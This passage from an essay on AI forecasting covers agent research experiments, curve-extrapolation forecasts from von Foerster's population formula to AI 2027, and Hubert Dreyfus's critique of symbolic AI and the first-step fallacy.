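But a second test supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made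 them harsher but wouldn't explain why the agents left so much of their budget unspent.

Agents do far better when they can measure their success. Anthropic gave nine of them a problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

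These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. An assistant that runs experiments quickly can double a team's pace even if it never produces a good idea. The possible speedup depends on how much of the work is choosing what to try, and Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI still rarely did high-level planning.

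## How have earlier forecasts drawn from growth curves turned out?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had extended a curve fitted to past growth, as many AI forecasters do. That date has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

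### An infinite population

In most species crowding slows growth, and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might be better at staying alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. With k close to 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, and the solution is a hyperbola. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering almost 2,000 years, and got

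N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was only 7%. Here is how the formula did after publication:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the actual population fell below its predictions only from about 1993. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

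The title was correct, but the population growth rate had peaked about twenty years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), puts the peak in the early 1960s, and other estimates put it a few years later, at about 2% a year. Under the formula, the rate should have kept climbing, to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Because the population had started out ahead of the curve, anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the change for decades.

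The trend broke because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the formula had no term for how many children people want. The paper was partly a warning, and von Foerster and colleagues recommended cutting the average family to just over two children. According to IBTimes UK, some readers took the paper as tongue-in-cheek.

The long record made the predicted date seem reliable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 30 years. But when they ran the formula backwards, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They treated this as a joke, though it showed that the formula couldn't hold at all dates.

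A plain exponential would have done much better. Growth of 2% a year from 3 billion people in 1960 gives 6.6 billion in 2000 and 9.8 billion in 2020. The 2020 figure is about a quarter too high, whereas the hyperbola's is more than three times the actual population. Both curves assume that nothing will slow the growth, but that assumption leads to a much larger error with the hyperbola.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's

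Moore's law is the usual example of a growth curve that held. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and this revised rate is the one that held for half a century. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 1,024-fold increase and the second a 32-fold increase. Chipmakers also planned around the law, which Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, called a set of industry expectations and goals. It therefore differs from a forecast of birth rates, because companies spend billions to make it come true.

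In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that Moore's law was part of a broader pattern. He described technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to make the next, so progress speeds up. He expected each technology to reach its limits eventually and be replaced by another. His main evidence was a chart of the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The chart covered five successive technologies, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. The line curved upward even on a logarithmic axis, because the doubling time was three years up to 1950, two years up to 1966, and one year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

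Critics say that Kurzweil chose favorable examples. His 49 machines were famous, and machines often become famous by being unusually good. But that can't explain most of the rise. Kurzweil's doubling times imply about 21 doublings between 1910 and 1966. If the last machine was ten times better than a typical machine of its time and the first was only typical, the choice of machines would account for just over three of those doublings.

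The charge is much more damaging to Kurzweil's other evidence, a list of milestones that get closer and closer together, from the first cells through fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. People remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so almost any such list will seem to accelerate towards the year it was written.

Kurzweil's predictions for specific dates have a mixed record. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that people would dictate most of their text by 2009, but they were still typing. In a 2001 essay, he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. Chipmakers are still fitting more transistors onto chips, though more slowly. Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions, so these few examples can't show how accurate he was overall.

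In 2001, Kurzweil thought that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year and that the pace would keep increasing. Part of that growth came from circuits running faster as they shrank, which largely stopped in the mid-2000s because of heat. Epoch AI later estimated that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips behind the AI boom, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold gain over 15 years, while yearly doubling would have brought a 33,000-fold gain. New kinds of chip kept performance per dollar growing, as Kurzweil predicted, but the growth did not speed up as he expected.

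### Calling the end too early

Some official forecasters made the opposite mistake. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the International Energy Agency, in successive editions of its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a level the world passed in 2016.

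Going from 23 gigawatts to 244 takes 3.4 doublings, the same number as going from a 16-hour time horizon to a work-month. The agency allowed about six years for each doubling, but each took about two. The agency doesn't present its main scenarios as forecasts, though. They are based on a given set of policies, and governments kept adding policies that favored solar. Still, after several editions with the same error, the agency had good reason to doubt its assumptions.

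United Nations demographers had similar trouble with birth rates. In countries where rates were falling, they repeatedly projected that the fall would slow down, but it didn't. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly. The fall in births that ruined the 1960 forecast also lasted longer than the demographers expected. They were surely right that birth rates can't fall forever, but the limit of zero was too far away to help them predict the next ten years.

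### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors", such as estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, rather than on a chart of AI abilities. Cotra used these anchors to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then extended the trends in chip prices, spending and training methods to project when someone could afford that much. The median estimate was around 2050.

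Cotra badly underestimated how quickly methods would improve, assuming that they would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that the requirement halved every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. That difference is far larger than any reasonable disagreement about the brain. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast earlier, to 2040.

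### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It ends with superintelligent AI in 2027. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year but had a median estimate of 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed.

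The most detailed attack on the forecast behind it came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explained, the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Adding up the ever shorter doublings gives

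H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6

where t is the time in months. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A model that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still be able to do a task of any length before the end of 2029.

The shape of this curve also means that the threshold for a superhuman coder hardly matters, though it should matter a great deal. One forecaster thought an AI would need a horizon of a month and a half of work to qualify, and another thought it would need a horizon of ten years. Going from the lower threshold to the higher one takes 28 months on an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling, but less than 8 months on this curve.

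The forecasters had reasons for the curve's shape, such as the idea that someone who can do a month-long project needs few new skills to do a year-long one. titotal doubted this and objected that they had fixed the 10% without evidence or any allowance for uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. The forecast dates came from the part of the curve that was already getting steep, though it is fair to say in the forecasters' defense that nobody meant the curve to hold to infinity.

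*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events. The measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons were almost exactly on a central path of the 2025 model but well behind the path on the group's shared graph, which contained an error.

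This doesn't settle the argument about the curve. After 12 months, titotal's formula gives an 80% horizon of 115 minutes, and an exponential with a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 95 minutes. METR can't measure a model's horizon accurately enough to tell those apart.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has meanwhile moved a long way in both directions. The definition varied a little, but was roughly AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual work:

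| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |

The first four dates are from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last follows from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the date about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's chart kept rising quickly and coding agents had become much more useful.

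In November 2025, when the forecast date was still moving later, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the revisions proved the scenario had never rested on sound analysis. A year later, the scenario's forecasters had returned to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

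The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had been somewhat reassured that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates. But this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods and one boom was driving all three trends.

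The median date moved almost three years later and then most of the way back within 20 months. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but swings this large are a better guide to the uncertainty than any of the individual dates.

### Careful forecasters who expected less

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was more cautious than Kokotajlo. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years and put the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 at 15%, down from 25%. This was reasonable, since progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than before and a single model might explain the difference.

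METR's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, released eight months apart, imply a doubling every 112 days. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double Greenblatt's earlier estimate. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. That is well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic, but METR's range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt may still prove nearly right.

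### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

The famous forecasts can't show how often forecasts like these come true, because people may remember successes and failures at different rates. Suppose half of 100 forecasts made by extending curves succeed. If people remember 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures, they remember 5 successes and 20 failures, and the method seems to work a fifth of the time. If those percentages are reversed, it seems to work four fifths of the time. Von Foerster's forecast is famous because it named a day for an absurd event, and Moore's because it lasted. Alexander's examples of people predicting the end of a trend too early come from a list compiled to make fun of such predictions.

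A complete series from one forecaster is better evidence. Every edition of the *World Energy Outlook* counts, including the unremarkable ones, so repeated errors in one direction reveal a bias in how the agency treated solar power. But the editions share assumptions, so ten of them amount to far fewer than ten independent tests, and they don't show how other people forecast AI. *AI 2027* has the advantage of making many measurable predictions in advance, and its authors graded the misses as well as the hits, although they were grading their own work.

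Solar power disproves the rule that forecasters should always expect growth to level off soon, and world population shows that a trend with a long history and a close fit isn't always safe to extend. The population case also suggests tracking the growth rate as well as the level when forecasting AI. In 1987 the world had more people than the formula predicted, but its growth rate was already less than three quarters of what the formula implied.

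## Why did Hubert Dreyfus think symbolic AI would fail?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon published the predictions in 1958 with a colleague, Allen Newell. The same year, the two men and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power those programs still lacked.

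The existing programs were impressive for their time. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The General Problem Solver compared the current situation with the goal and searched for an action that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent has to reduce the distance to the school and can do that by car, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

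These programs were based on the idea that thinking could consist of changing symbols according to rules. The rules respond only to a symbol's form, so a program can process the word "dog" without knowing what a dog is. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart), Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits in a computer could serve as these symbols and stand for anything, including features of the real world.

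Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), students told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, which hired Hubert to evaluate its AI work. RAND released his report over the objections of the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

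In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He found the same pattern of early success and later stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating such successes as progress toward the final goal. But stagnation can also mean that a problem is hard and needs more time, so Dreyfus had to find something wrong with the approach itself.

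### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus attacked the assumption that all thinking breaks down into separate, definite steps. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided that assumption into four.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on/off switches. If it does, the brain is already an example of a digital machine that can think. Dreyfus cited physiologists who had found that a neuron adds up its inputs in graded amounts before it fires. He suggested that the rate of firing might carry the information, which would make the brain more like an analog device. He also pointed out that even a brain made of switches might not run a program of rules. The biological assumption is the least important of the four, because Newell and Simon explicitly did not assume that brains and computers have similar hardware.

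Researchers who offered their programs as explanations of human thought needed the psychological assumption that the mind follows rules like those in a program, perhaps unconsciously. To test one program, they compared its steps with what a person said aloud while solving the same problem. Dreyfus objected that the match had five exceptions, which they reported but didn't explain. Chess players also seemed to work quite differently from the programs. MIT's Mac Hack program once considered 26,000 alternatives in 15 minutes to choose a move, while a person considers 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus thought that a strong player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before calculating.

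A researcher can give up this claim about the mind and fall back on the epistemological assumption, that rules can describe all intelligent behavior even if nobody follows them. Equations describe the planets' orbits even though the planets don't solve them. Similarly, a cyclist stays upright by steering through curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, usually without knowing this rule. If such rules exist for everything people do, a computer could follow them and behave just as intelligently.

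Dreyfus accepted that physics could in principle describe every movement of a human body. But those equations describe matter and energy, whereas AI researchers were trying to write rules about meanings. Their nearest thing to a success was in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky and others had found rules for which sentences are grammatical. These rules don't explain how people use sentences. For example, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors, although it breaks any sensible rule about what fits inside a pen.

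The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts that a program can take in one by one. Symbolic AI depends on this assumption because a digital computer must receive its input in separate, definite pieces. Marvin Minsky of MIT estimated that ordinary good sense requires about 100,000 pieces of knowledge and that very great intelligence requires about a million, and he told doubters to multiply the figures by ten. Dreyfus replied that even a chair is more than a collection of facts, since recognizing one involves knowing how people sit, get tired and furnish rooms.

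Dreyfus had a better example from the AI researcher John McCarthy, who treated being at home as a physical state, like being inside a particular building. But a person can be at home while in the backyard, and someone who has bought a house but hasn't moved in can stand in its living room without being at home. Brey notes that the psychological and epistemological assumptions often rest on the ontological one, because rules that ignore context are unlikely to capture a world where the facts depend on context.

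### Knowing how and knowing that

Dreyfus traced these assumptions back to Plato, who held that people know something only if they can state it in explicit definitions. On this view, a cook who works by taste has no knowledge. In modern terms, Plato wanted to turn all practical skill ("knowing how") into facts that can be stated ("knowing that"). But memorizing the formula about curvature doesn't give a beginner the cyclist's ability to stay upright.

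Dreyfus took his alternative mainly from two twentieth-century philosophers. Martin Heidegger argued that people are already busy with something and see things as useful, in the way or not worth noticing, rather than first perceiving neutral objects and then working out what they are for. Someone who goes into the kitchen to make tea sees a kettle to fill, not a metal container with certain dimensions. Maurice Merleau-Ponty added that a skilled body can deal with its surroundings without analyzing them, as when a person reaches for a cup while talking. Dreyfus concluded that practical know-how comes first, that people extract explicit facts from it when they need them, and that a machine would need a body to have this know-how.

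One objection to Dreyfus is that a process can feel quite different from the mechanism that produces it. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and a fierce critic of Dreyfus, pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that a clear blue sky looks continuous although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Papert was right on this point, because following rules unconsciously might feel exactly like zeroing in. Dreyfus needed an argument that didn't depend on what thinking feels like.

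### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus's best argument starts from a problem in machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of the field, imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A human reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, but a program needs a rule, such as choosing the kind of pen that a box would fit into. Minsky proposed giving programs enough everyday physics to apply such a rule.

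Dreyfus replied that the same words, whispered in a James Bond film, might well refer to a fountain pen with something hidden inside. The rule about size is fine, but the program needs a second rule for when to apply it, one that distinguishes spy stories from nursery stories. It then needs a third rule for applying the second, and so on. Dreyfus took this regress of rules from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

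Suppose a programmer picks whispering as a sign of a spy story. Children also whisper when they hide a toy, so whether whispering indicates a spy story depends on the wider situation. The program must identify that situation from further signs, whose meaning depends on a still wider situation. A computer has to stop this regress somewhere, and it can do so only with data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card.

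Starting instead with the widest context, human life in general, and working down doesn't solve the problem. Almost anything can matter in human life, so selecting the features that matter now takes the sense of relevance that the programmer was trying to build. Writing down the background as more facts doesn't help either, because the program must then judge the relevance of those facts too.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always already in some situation, with expectations carried over from the moment before, so they never have to work out from scratch which situation they are in. He considered a machine that would start with a few built-in responses, like a baby's response to smiles, and learn everything else. He granted that this might avoid the regress, but he knew of nobody working on it and couldn't see how fixed responses would become flexible ones.

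The argument is strong against attempts to write down common sense as a list of rules and facts, but much weaker against machines in general. A regress of rules can end in a mechanism that responds correctly without needing another rule, and something in the human brain must do this already. Dreyfus gave good reasons to think that explicit rules about boxes and pens are not enough, but he didn't show that a computer can't contain such a mechanism.

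### Which facts matter in a horse race?

The difficulty of picking out what matters is known as the relevance problem, and Dreyfus illustrated it with betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past performance. Occasionally something else decides the race, and no list of the possibilities is ever complete. For example, the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner.

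Suppose a program has Minsky's million facts and can check a million items a second. It could check each fact individually in one second, but the goldenrod matters only if this horse is allergic to it and the plant grows near this track and is now in flower, so the program would have to consider facts in combination. A million facts can form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three, which would take more than 5,000 years to check. There are about 250,000 times as many groups of four.

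A sensible programmer wouldn't make the program check every group. Papert complained that Dreyfus habitually assumed the most obvious method and then declared the problem unsolvable when it failed. A program could use an index that links allergies to pollen and pollen to the season, so that it looked up only a few facts. This solves the speed problem, but whoever builds the index has to decide in advance what is relevant to what, and the program still has to judge which links are worth following in each case. For example, a jockey's fight with the owner matters if the jockey might lose on purpose. It probably doesn't matter if they were arguing about football, unless the owner was angry enough to hire another jockey.

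Papert also replied that people overlook things all the time. A bettor who never thinks about goldenrod may lose money, but nobody would call that bettor unintelligent. Dreyfus had said that a machine that left out possibly relevant facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, and Papert answered that so would any human. This is a fair answer to the claim that people can take account of infinitely many facts, but it doesn't explain how people can ignore nearly everything they know at any given moment, usually without harm.

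### What Dreyfus thought computers could do

Dreyfus didn't think that every kind of intelligent activity raised this problem. He divided them into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | yes |
| Simple-formal | tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs in simple logic | yes |
| Complex-formal | chess, go, planning | only partly |
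| Non-formal | riddles, everyday language, open-ended problems | no |

Meaning and context don't matter in the associationistic area, and the rules and meanings are completely explicit in the formal areas. A simple-formal problem is small enough for a computer to calculate, while a complex-formal one has far too many possibilities to check one by one. Dreyfus thought people handle complex-formal problems with the same sense of relevance they use in everyday life, and that programmers would get stuck trying to imitate it. He recommended that people and computers work together, with the person choosing where to look and the machine doing the calculation. By 1972 he could cite a program that had solved an open problem in the mathematics of lattices while a mathematician guided it.

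Papert criticized the distinction between the two formal areas. A typical checkers position has about 7 legal moves and a typical chess position about 30. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering 7⁶ sequences in checkers, or about 118,000, and 30⁶ in chess, or 729 million. A computer that could consider 729 million sequences would see six moves ahead in chess and between ten and eleven in checkers. This is a difference of degree, and how much it matters depends on the computer's speed. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine a thousand or a million times as powerful could do.

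### A lost game of chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything. That was literally true, but he had also written that computers were probably near the limit of what they could do.

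Dreyfus still believed in the boundary in 1972. He called himself a rank amateur and observed that the chess program Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years. He wrote that it seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers.

Dreyfus mistook the limit of a slow computer for a permanent one. Mac Hack's 26,000 alternatives in 15 minutes come to about 29 a second. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. If the two counts are roughly comparable, search speed grew almost seven-million-fold in 30 years, doubling every 16 months. Papert had been right to insist that the size of the machine mattered, and Simon's prediction for chess came true 30 years late.

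Dreyfus was right, however, that computers and grandmasters play chess differently. Deep Blue won by searching far more positions than any person could, while a grandmaster considers only a tiny number. Its win is therefore weak evidence about whether rules can reproduce human judgment in situations that no computer can search through.

### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, known as the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves the same, because logic alone doesn't guarantee that moving a cup leaves the color of the walls unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer might have to write up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action doesn't change.

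A natural solution is to give the program a rule that things stay the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this rule can fail even in a simple example. Someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a person. The program should conclude that the person dies. But the rule also allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded for no reason during the wait and the person lived, because each story contained only one exception to the rule.

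Researchers found ways around this. In 1991, for example, Raymond Reiter showed how to write one statement for each property that lists everything that could change that property. In the example with 1,000 properties, about 1,000 such statements replace the 100,000. This largely solved the technical problem for programs whose actions and properties someone has already listed.

Dreyfus's problem concerns an earlier step, deciding what to put on the list. A statement about what can change a horse's chances of winning would have to include goldenrod, quarrels and everything else that might matter. Work on the frame problem showed that logic can handle change efficiently, but not that anyone can write down the background in advance.

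### Expert systems and Cyc

The best test of Dreyfus's claim about symbolic AI came after his book, when researchers in the 1970s and 1980s built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended treatments for serious infections. In one evaluation, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer order needed, and saved millions of dollars a year.

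These results were better than a reader of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* might have expected, especially in medicine. But the systems failed easily outside their narrow fields. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat joked that a program for skin diseases would diagnose a rusty old car with measles. XCON also needed constant rewriting as the company's products changed. The market for expert systems shrank sharply around 1990. This only partly supports Dreyfus, because the market also suffered when cheaper ordinary computers soon matched the expensive specialized ones many companies had bought.

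Lenat thought that programs like these needed common sense, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to write it all down in logic. No other project has tested the ontological assumption so directly. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc eventually held tens of millions of rules and facts and had some specialized uses, but it never came close to a person's general understanding.

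The result can be judged against Minsky's estimate that a million pieces of knowledge should be enough for very great intelligence, or ten million for someone who doubted him. Cyc passed both numbers. A defender could answer that Minsky required the knowledge to be properly organized and that Lenat organized it the wrong way. That may be true, but organizing knowledge so that the right piece comes up at the right moment is the relevance problem again.

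Symbolic programs are still very useful for scheduling flights, verifying chip designs and checking mathematical proofs, where people make the rules explicit before the program starts. Dreyfus expected such programs to succeed at problems of this kind, though he underestimated how large the problems could be. He correctly predicted that symbolic AI would not produce a program with a person's general ability to understand everyday language.

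### Symbolic programs or all digital computers?

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined several famous predictions about AI and judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the difficulties facing the methods of the 1960s. That judgment seems fair, but it covers only one research program. Dreyfus's critics and defenders still disagree about whether he meant his criticism to apply only to that program or to any AI that runs on a digital computer.

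Dreyfus's words support both readings. In 1965 he wrote that significant progress on the harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. Papert quotes a later article in which Dreyfus said that digital computers could not behave intelligently. But in the 1972 book he described human abilities as impossible to program "using presently conceivable techniques", which leaves room for new ones. He never claimed that all artificial thought was impossible, and he accepted that a machine with a body might be intelligent if its parts were similar enough to a human being's.

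Dreyfus even conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry. This concession seriously weakens the broader claim, because the simulation would need no rules about pens or horses. One of his two replies was that such a machine would be processing information about chemistry, not the information that the brain processes. That may be true, but if its simulated neurons produced sensible answers, the machine would still be a digital computer behaving intelligently.

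His other answer was that the laws of physics might rule out so large a calculation. He cited an estimate by Hans Bremermann that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. This limit is far too high to support his argument. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms. A simulation that treated them as simple particles, updated each one 10¹⁵ times a second and processed 1,000 bits per update would handle 10⁴⁴ bits per second. Bremermann's limit allows one gram of computer to process 2,000 times as much. Nobody can build such a computer, but Dreyfus needed to show that the calculation was impossible in principle.

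Later events have also contradicted the broader claim. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose and can usually tell which sense of "pen" a sentence uses, though they do it with neural networks trained on examples instead of with handwritten rules. Dreyfus's argument was therefore more accurate as a criticism of handwritten rules, where it anticipated the failure of Cyc, than as a description of the limits of digital computers.

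## Does early success show that a research programme will reach its goal?

Dreyfus also made a more general criticism, known as the first-step fallacy, about what anyone can infer from a program's progress. It applies to METR's chart as much as to the Logic Theorist. Dreyfus took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the translation researcher who made up the story about the toy box.

Bar-Hillel, commenting on a June 1966 meeting of AI researchers, complained that people who got a computer to do something new tended to treat the remaining steps as a matter of technical skill. He thought getting a computer to do something a little was much easier than getting it from there to doing it well.

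In 1972 Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's criticism that researchers underestimated the distance to their goal, and found it too generous. He argued that a step counts as a first step only if there is reason to think that more steps like it would reach the goal, and that the AI programs of the 1960s might be "strides in the opposite direction". In 2012 he added that people who talk about a first step have already assumed a successful last one. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (White, 2019) quotes his joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

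### The episodes

Dreyfus collected examples for more than forty years. Most of those in the table come from his early work, and the last comes from *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992).

| Early success | What people expected next | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical dictionary that translated word by word (1954) | fully automatic translation of high quality | after about $20 million of research, a 1966 government report saw no prospect of useful machine translation |
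| Herbert Gelernter's program for proving school geometry theorems (1959) | interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | none by 1965 |
| Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to sort patterns | in June 1963, a machine that would type out any conversation by the fall | performance fell quickly as tasks got harder |
| Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra word problems (1964) | conversation with computers in ordinary language | no more general version by 1972 |
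| Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which obeyed English commands to move simulated blocks | general AI, by extending and combining such "micro-worlds" | programs could not understand children's stories |

STUDENT is the clearest example of a program that improved without getting much closer to understanding ordinary English. Bobrow chose algebra problems because their language was easier to handle. The program cut each sentence into pieces and relied on those pieces forming equations with a solution. It always read "times" as multiplication, so it would turn "the number of times I went to the movies" into "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Ordinary conversation has no equations that can be used to work out what a sentence means, so more work on algebra problems would not have helped much with it. Bobrow was careful to say that the program understood only a restricted subset of English,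 but Marvin Minsky told the readers of *Scientific American* that it understood English.

Dreyfus later added to his examples the attempt by Rodney Brooks's group at MIT to go from insect-like robots to a humanoid one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was involved in the project. White reports Dreyfus's disappointment that nobody connected with it published an account of why it failed. Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students. By 2012 Dreyfus was making the same charge against people who expected a technological singularity.

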